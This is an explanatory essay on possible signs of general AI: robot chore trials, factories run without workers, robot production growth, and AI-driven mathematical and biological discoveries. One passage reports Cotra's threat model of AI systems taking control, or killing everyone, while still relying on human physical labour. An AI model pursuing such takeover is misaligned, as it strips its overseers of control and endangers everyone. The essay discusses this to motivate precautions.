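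Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test so far. In September 2026 it sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and gave no partial credit. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, taking no more than a minute on each, or fold a towel within three minutes with its corners aligned to within an inch. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

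The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Figure had first trained the model on Index, its large collection of videos of people's everyday actions. A version with the same design and chore data, but without Index, succeeded in about 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). Since Index was the only difference, the comparison is good evidence that training on videos of people doing many things helped the robot do these three chores in new places.

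It is weaker evidence of a general household robot. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other locations, so only the homes and objects were new. The time limits were also generous, since the robot had 15 minutes to pick up 15 toys, which would take a person a minute or two. Figure designed, ran and scored the test. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody independent has reviewed the results, and that a household product would have to work almost perfectly around children, pets and hot appliances. If the robot had a 56% chance of completing each chore, it would complete all three in a given home only about 18% of the time.

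Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. It predicted the largest model's error very accurately from the smaller runs. But this error measures how well a model predicts recorded movements, so we can't use the trend to estimate how much data a robot would need to succeed 99% of the time.

### New tasks and new bodies

A robot can succeed with new objects in a new home while doing only chores it has practiced. Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 on chores for which they had collected no robot data. It managed several short ones straight away, including scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer ones, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex to do from a single instruction, so a person had to coach the robot one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

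Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that success with the air fryer rose from 5% to 95% with human coaching. Ai and colleagues then used the coaches' instructions to train a model that supplies the steps itself, and the robot did about as well on its own as with a live coach. Teaching a robot this way takes little effort, because nobody has to demonstrate the movements. But the coach has already worked out what to do next, which is a part of the problem that the coffee test was designed to include.

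The air fryer may also have been less new than it seemed. The team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own training data, and a public dataset included another robot using one. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes an arm in that footage opening the drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that they have too much data to be certain which tasks are "unseen". They report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

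They also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e, although all its folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' practice at controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with these arms. π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, rather than copying the operators of the small robots, who tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table.

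This was a fair comparison of two newcomers to a machine, but it didn't compare the robot with a person folding by hand. The arms were also not wholly new to the model, because its training data included other jobs done with the UR5e, such as organising plastic containers. What was new was the combination of task and robot.

| What is new | Strongest result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Helix 2.5 handled toys, towels and bedding absent from its chore data | Familiar kinds of object |
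| Place | Helix 2.5 completed 56% of attempts in 30 homes | Three practiced chores |
| Task | π0.7 did short new tasks unaided and longer ones with coaching | Similar recordings in the training data |
| Robot body | π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of attempts | The model had other UR5e data |

None of these experiments attempted the coffee test, which combines at least new objects, a new place, conversation and planning. The experiments are also hard to compare. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* notes that outsiders had no common method for verifying the π0.7 results, because each team uses its own conditions and criteria for success. A shared test would need independent judges and homes that no company had visited.

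The companies' products are consistent with these limits. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest models to each application. Buyers of NEO, 1X's $20,000 home robot, will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

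### The record of self-driving cars

Forecasters have been predicting self-driving cars for longer than household robots, and their record suggests caution about a 56% success rate. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert. The best one travelled about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. This rapid progress encouraged bold predictions. In 2012 Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

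Neither prediction came true on time, but driverless taxis did arrive. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides without safety drivers near Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo maps each area in detail before it offers rides there, and remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat.

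These cars drive themselves only within limits their operators set, though they still meet new situations every day because no two journeys have the same traffic. But Waymo prepares the place in advance, which the coffee test doesn't allow. Driving in an unmapped town in another country would be closer to that test.

The forecasts probably failed because an impressive drive is weak evidence of how often rare failures happen. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a death would be *e*^(−*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3. So a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, far more than any demonstration covers, before its operator could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

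The same arithmetic applies in a house. Even if Figure's robot had succeeded in all 420 attempts, its true failure rate could have been as high as 3/420, or about 0.7%. At ten chores a day, that would mean 26 failures a year. Most would be minor, such as a badly folded towel, so home robots could become useful at a lower standard of reliability than self-driving cars. But a robot that cooks will sometimes handle a hot pan near a child, which requires a standard closer to the one for driving.

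### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but had great trouble matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing and grasping effortless because they inherit so much of the machinery for it, and they underestimate how much of that machinery an engineer would have to rebuild.

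The Queensland Brain Institute describes the same contrast, noting that turning on a tap, folding a towel and picking up an object are hard for computers. It argues that robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas are already agile enough for housework, and that the difficulty is in making sense of the world. The coffee experiment with human hands supports this, since Claude failed at recognising things and looking around.

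Recent results still fit Moravec's ordering. Twenty-nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a leading robot fails in almost half of its attempts at three chores it has practiced. But robots can now fold towels, and the way they learned to do it suggests that a lack of data may also help explain Moravec's paradox. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think, but hardly anyone has recorded how they move their hands. If missing data is the main obstacle, robots should improve as companies collect more of it. So far they have, with success rates rising as π0.5 trained on data from more homes and Helix 2.5 trained on more videos of people.

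That doesn't refute Moravec, because the people in Figure's videos have the skills that evolution gave them, and the robot learns from the results, much as language models learn from human writing. Physical skill may be very hard to develop from nothing but much easier to copy. If so, the gap between reasoning and housework could close faster than the paradox implies, at least for chores that people film often. Recordings would help less with rare accidents, or with judging by touch whether a jar lid is about to give way.

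### Does general intelligence include physical skill?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", that being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. Most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks, or to recognise when to ask for help, more fundamental. Human cases support this view. A person who becomes paralysed can no longer make coffee but is no less intelligent, so it would be odd to deny that a system is intelligent because its gripper is clumsy.

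Others consider physical tasks central. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests for AGI. Foresight Institute treats coffee-making as competent tool use, and suggests that one path to full human intelligence might follow evolution's, in which skill with tools came early. On this view, physical tasks test abilities that text does not. Unlike an exam question, a kitchen contains hundreds of irrelevant objects, has important items out of sight in cupboards, and changes when someone makes a mistake.

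Morris and colleagues accept that part of this argument may be right. They say a system may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks, which could make a body critical to some routes to AGI. They doubt that passing Marcus's five tests would be sufficient for AGI, though failing some of them may show that a system falls short.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of the coffee test is cognitive. Finding the kettle and noticing that pressing the wrong button caused a problem take perception and reasoning, and a paralysed person could direct a helper through both. So even someone who counts only cognitive tasks should expect a general system to pass the test with a person acting as its hands, and should take a failure there much more seriously than a failure to grip the mug.

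Robots working in unfamiliar places would matter more under OpenAI's definition, if that definition covers manual work. Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant to include robots, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

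## Would manufacturing without human workers be a sign?

Engineers design a factory around its machines, fix the position of every part and keep out whatever the machines can't handle. A robot might therefore assemble kettles for weeks without a mistake even if it could never find one in an unfamiliar kitchen.

"Manufacturing without human workers" can mean several things. Machines might make one model of kettle with nobody in the building, which takes almost no general ability. An AI system might adapt those machines to make toasters, or it might handle everything from design to delivery when someone requests a kettle that people with arthritis can lift. AI systems might also run the mines, power stations and chip factories that produce the computers they run on, which would take more general ability than any one person has.

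### Machines that repeat one process

*Fixed automation* is machinery that people set up to make one product or repeat one process. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* describes a plant in Japan, run by the robot maker FANUC, where robots assemble other robots for up to 30 days with nobody present. At a Philips factory in the Netherlands, nine people work alongside 128 robot arms that make electric shavers. They check samples of the finished shavers, deal with faults the machines can't correct, and reprogram the lines whenever Philips launches a new model.

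Journalists call factories without human workers "dark factories", because machines can work without lights. The best known is the phone factory that the Chinese company Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* claims that it operates "without any human workers on site". New Atlas quotes Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as saying only that "100% of the key processes are automated." *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that people still load components into the machines that make the circuit boards and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

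Schmidt, a journalist who toured the factory at Xiaomi's invitation, found more people than that. *Factory visit at Xiaomi* puts the degree of automation at 81%. Workers clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when an alarm sounds. A line needs 220 employees to make 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needs about 450 to make 300. Output per employee is about four times as high, but if all 11 lines need as many people, the "dark" factory employs about 2,400.

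In some dark factories, the staff have only moved elsewhere. 武 and 洪 visited two dark factories in north-eastern China for the state news agency Xinhua (*探访“黑灯工厂”*, 2026). At one, which processes ore, staff control the whole plant from a centre two kilometres away. At the other, which makes machine tools, the only job the reporters specifically credit to AI algorithms is spotting open flames and people smoking.

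AI controls production more directly at a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, where a system runs a distillation column by operating two valves. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that in early 2022 the system ran the column for 35 days without an operator stepping in, and used 40% less steam. Yokogawa, which helped develop the system, says in *“A world's first” is now routine* that it went on to work for a full year and is still in regular use.

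People did a great deal to make that possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the system on it. They checked its behaviour against their knowledge of the process, and trained it further if they could not explain an action or see a clear energy saving. Operators reviewed its recommendations before it took over. Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026) points out that AlphaGo learned by the same general method, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The comparison is a good one because in both cases people supplied a simulator and a score, and the system became very good at a single task.

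### Switching to a new product

A production line would be better evidence if an AI system adapted it to a new product. Xiaomi can now convert a line to a new phone model in ten hours instead of a week, but Schmidt attributes this to a modular design. Engineers made the equipment easy to rearrange, and one phone is much like another. The factory's AI makes smaller adjustments by itself. For example, if the weather makes an adhesive thicker, it recalculates the pump pressure, which corrects a process people have already worked out.

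A harder trial would be to have the system make a product the line wasn't designed for, such as a hearing aid, and count the hours of engineering help it needed. Success would show that the system could learn new tasks with the same equipment, but would be little evidence that it could do work outside the factory.

Humanoid robots appeal to manufacturers partly because one machine could, in principle, move from job to job. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, claimed that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. But Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating …?*, reports that, according to BMW's spokesman, only one robot worked in the South Carolina plant at any time, and it was practicing picking up and placing parts outside production hours.

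The robot later did this job on the live line, taking sheet-metal parts from a container and placing them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts handled over 1,250 hours, and Torka's BMW press release, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, gives the same totals. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the trial used two robots.

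Figure wanted its robots to place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles, need no human intervention during a shift, and complete each cycle in 84 seconds. It published these targets but not the success and intervention rates its robots achieved. At three parts per cycle, its totals come to about 30,000 cycles, or 150 seconds of running time per cycle. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the rest of the line, so this doesn't prove that they were too slow.

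BMW says it chose that part of the plant because machines already did most of the work there and the staff were used to introducing new ones. *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka) describes a different job for the newer Figure 03, which will sort parts into trolleys for the employees who assemble the cars. This is some evidence that Figure's approach can cover more than one task. But Figure is developing the robot for the new job both at the plant and at its own premises, so people are still doing much of the adapting.

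Xiaomi has tried humanoid robots on its own car line. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that two robots spent three hours fitting nuts and succeeded 90.2% of the time, with a cycle as short as 76 seconds. At that pace they would complete about 142 cycles, of which about 14 would fail. According to *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* (Zhang and Xing, 2026), Xiaomi's Lei Jun wrote that one success in the laboratory can be worth 10,000 failures, but a factory needs 10,000 successes out of 10,000.

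### From a brief to a delivered product

Suppose someone asks an AI system for 5,000 of the kettles for people with arthritis. It has to choose a shape and a material, order the moulds, find suppliers and agree prices with them. When the first lids come out warped, it has to work out whether the cause is the plastic, the temperature of the mould or its own design. A supplier may go bankrupt, or a safety test may fail. The system could hire people or existing factories for the physical work, so it wouldn't need robots of its own.

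This test resembles Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, but the score depends on whether the kettle works. Success by the same system at also delivering a bicycle lock and a hospital bed would be strong evidence of generality, because the products' faults would have little in common. A single product would be less convincing, because the system might pass by buying an existing light kettle and relabeling it.

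In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that much of what manufacturers know is not in any text an AI system could read. They consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which problems on a particular machine.

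Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the specialists' work is profitable, and that the systems may also become good enough at learning that they can start a new job badly and improve by trial and error. Only that kind of learning would be a sign of general ability, because a system trained on one chip factory's procedures might be no help with warped lids.

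### An AI population that needs nobody

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a much more demanding milestone. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely with the chips, power supply, factories and robots it already has. Cotra wanted something more concrete than "AGI", a term she finds too vague to be worth much argument. She published the idea in the same January post in Planned Obsolescence in which she denied that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI.

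To keep running, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain and eventually replace the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could make it no more efficient, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations.

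Long-term growth would be harder still. Mines run out, and heavy industry heats and pollutes its surroundings. A geomagnetic storm could threaten the whole system. Cotra concludes that the AI systems would have to discover new science and invent technology well beyond what people have now. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population, able to continue for centuries if everyone died, might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036.

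Ability alone would not meet this definition. If people still built and repaired the power stations, an AI system that knew how to do that work might not have enough robots to take over in time. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay has a substantive disagreement with her, which the milestone makes visible.

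Her other reason is that she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Later in 2026 she divided the milestone into levels, again in Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce some output without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left, as has happened in chess. No major sector has reached even adequacy. Farms have far more machinery than they did in the year 1000, but the combine harvesters would sit idle without people. FANUC's month without staff doesn't qualify as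 adequacy, because its factory depends on people elsewhere.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He once watched small delivery robots work well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they weren't, although he knew of no breakthrough they still needed. He also doubts that robots will soon match a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. The BMW trial gives Lee some support, since the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, and Figure retired that generation of robots soon afterwards.

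They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated economy would still need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough to fill the gaps. Lee replies that the gaps are spread around the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls.

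### How fast could robots build more robots?

If robots could build the factories that make robots, production might grow extremely fast. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories. Finally, nanotechnology, which builds things at the molecular scale, speeds up this cycle until the amount of physical labour doubles in days.

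If production starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Sixteen doublings would bring that to about a billion a year. How long this would take depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time for 16 doublings |
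|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Robotic arms today | 128 years |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots today | 13 years |
| 6 months | Humanoid robots today | 8 years |
| 5 days | An example of Forethought's last stage | 80 days |

Epoch AI warns that the trend in humanoid robots starts from a tiny and unusual base. It also assumes that people run the factories, so its estimates don't show whether robots could build more robots by themselves. Robotic arms have been useful for decades, yet their numbers have grown slowly, which shows that a working machine doesn't always lead to a rapid rise in production.

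Materials might also run short. Davidson and Hadshar guess they would not, because people have got around past shortages by using less, finding substitutes or improving their mines. One reader of *The industrial explosion* on LessWrong objected that humanity spent most of its history at the limit of what the land could feed. Each is right about a different period, but neither period had machines that could double in number within days.

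An industrial explosion would be a very late sign of general AI. Davidson and Hadshar describe it as happening after AI has greatly increased the amount of thinking that gets done. By the time robot factories were multiplying, few people would still need evidence that AI was general.

### Empty factories and missing robots

A factory could run without human workers and still not show progress toward general AI, because engineers can remove the need for general ability. Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026) reports a forecast by Gartner and Warburg Research that the first car plant with only robots on its assembly line will open by 2030. It lists two jobs that carmakers have not yet automated, installing the wiring and fitting out the interior. To automate these jobs, carmakers would have to fundamentally redesign the car's structure or the way they plan production. The forecast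 could therefore come true because engineers had made cars easier for robots to build.

Such a plant would be only weak evidence of general AI, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a general system would succeed in running it with probability 0.9, and specialised machinery with probability 0.85. These numbers are invented, but FANUC and Philips suggest that the second should be high for a product that engineers can plan around. An observer who initially gave a 10% chance that the system was general would raise it to about 10.5% after seeing the plant run.

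A more informative question is who deals with unexpected problems. All About Industries reports Xiaomi's claim that two workshops at its air-conditioner factory in Wuhan run without any human intervention "under normal conditions". A general system would matter most in abnormal conditions, such as when a supplier changed a material without notice. If people handle every such case, the factory is using fixed automation, even if it runs without workers the rest of the time.

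Using manufacturing without human workers as a sign could also give a false negative, because general AI could exist for years before anyone built enough robots for it. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but his median estimate for self-sufficiency is 50 years. On his forecast, someone who waited for this sign might overlook general AI for decades. Cotra expects a much shorter delay, so on her forecast, waiting for her milestone would be less misleading.

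Price could keep people in factories even if robots could replace them. Lee expects companies to buy cheap, specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. Employing a person to carry a box of parts to a machine may cost less than using a humanoid robot that can walk, so the person's presence isn't evidence of how intelligent the available AI is.

A test could avoid both errors by having people do the physical work while the AI does all the thinking, as in the coffee experiment with human hands. Cotra and Lee discuss workers with cameras and earpieces who follow exact instructions from an AI system. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can. This arrangement is also close to Forethought's first stage. If an AI system could direct people with no factory experience to make an unfamiliar product,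 and diagnose faults as they arose, that would be much better evidence of general ability than a factory staffed only by robots.

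## Would scientific discoveries and AI research be a sign?

A scientific discovery would not necessarily show that a system is general, even though nobody can plan the route to a new proof in detail beforehand. Narrow systems can produce new ideas too. AlphaGo could only play Go, yet in its second game against Lee Sedol it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and it went on to win.

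A proof can closely resemble that move, especially if its author writes it in Lean, a *proof assistant*. Lean is software that takes a proof as code, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Failed attempts use only computing time, so a system can practice on millions of problems. Google DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. A narrow system can therefore prove difficult theorems.

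The comparison with Go is limited because a Go player chooses among at most 361 points, whereas a mathematician may define a new object or borrow a method from another field. Lean also provides no test of whether a theorem is worth proving. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

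The best reason to take recent theorems more seriously than a Go move is that they come from general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra has resolved open problems in mathematics, learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 and completed many of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. A theorem shows how far the model can go in mathematics, so evidence of its breadth has to come from the other results. What a theorem shows about the model also depends on how much people contributed by choosing the problem, supplying ideas or checking the answer.

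### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians write problems whose answers they already know, so software can check a model's answer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra has since reached 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

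The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The rise is still very large, but solving these problems isn't discovery, because the people who wrote them already knew the answers.

Epoch AI also collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved one from Will Brian, a conjecture he had published with Paul Larson in 2019 and failed several times to prove. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and plans to write up the solution for publication.

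A success like this doesn't show how many attempts failed. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes but not its failures. They often don't disclose the cost or how much a mathematician guided the model, and the solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems, and they designed a test to fix most of these shortcomings.

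### Sixty-eight conjectures

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, had criticised people for using it to measure AI. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Epoch AI reports his estimate that only three to five of the solved problems were as important as the ones in the new test.

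For the test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access or human guidance, but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt succeeded only if a checker built to resist cheating accepted a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

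GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent more freely on further attempts, and Astra resolved three more conjectures. In all, they spent over $220,000 on five solutions.

One of the five is a conjecture Erdős made in 1931 about sets of *n* different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7. He proposed that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The largest number is 8/16 of 2^*n* in the first set and 7/16 in the second, and mathematicians had found sets where it is about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction above zero, some set goes below it. To understand the proof, Bloom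 reworked it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

Repeated attempts suggest that success depended more on the problem than on luck. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. These September results may understate its mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. They also don't measure how original the arguments are. A problem that people have worked on for decades may need only a combination of known methods that everyone missed.

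This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can do some research mathematics on its own once someone has posed the problem, as Bloom did here. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI has announced far more results than Astra achieved in that test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The blogger thezvi includes the company's account of the work in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

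OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each, a fiftieth of the cost per solution in Epoch AI's test. Some of the difference could be because OpenAI's problems were easier, and some because Epoch AI's figure includes the cost of every conjecture that Astra could not resolve, while OpenAI's covers only the ten solutions it announced.

OpenAI had also said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but people had supplied more of the ideas than the announcement suggested.

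In September, OpenAI claimed to have resolved a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a massive AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

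A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many include Lean proofs. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that one manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven prize problems. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

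Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, so readers of those manuscripts mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title. The others remain unverified until specialists have read them, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes an earlier challenge with ten research problems, reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In that challenge's second round, each proof went to two or three referees. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews. Lean can save referees some of that work, but they would still have to judge which results are new or important.

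### A dispute over enzymes

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists", about *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Biologists usually search for new ones with software that looks for features specified in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, tested whether Claude would notice such features.

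The team gave Claude five examples of the enzymes and asked it to find interesting new ones. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that around 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and processed about 210 million tokens, or pieces of text. That is roughly 1,000 tokens per enzyme, or less than two pages. The agents narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

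One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Its laboratory found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, but Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown.

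Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he found the enzymes in 2022 and recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had not published this, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for work. Anthropic's agents had also analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment as he had. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

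Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but he told CNN that information about it might have reached the model through training (carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thinks it more plausible that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Some of Mestre's findings may also have been public, since a company filed a patent covering his enzymes in 2023.

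Who found the system first matters for scientific credit but not for judging Claude's ability. If Claude noticed the repeats unaided, it showed the same skill even if someone in Copenhagen had noticed them earlier. If it learned about them from Mestre's drafts, it was recalling them. Anthropic could help settle which happened by publishing its exact prompts and repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work.

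A second result, in November, had firmer experimental support. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes a search for *vaults*, hollow protein structures that biologists had found in animal and plant cells. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search a database of 15 billion proteins and found similar proteins in many groups of bacteria. They made 15 of these in the laboratory, and seven assembled into vault-like particles.

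Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier research had pointed to such proteins. He considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate what Claude contributed from what Anthropic's money contributed.

| Work | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the ideas | Who or what checked it |
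|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians who knew the answers | The model | Software |
| Erdős conjectures | Bloom | The model, with published methods | Lean |
| OpenAI's ten results | OpenAI | Astra, partly from uncited work | Outside experts, after release |
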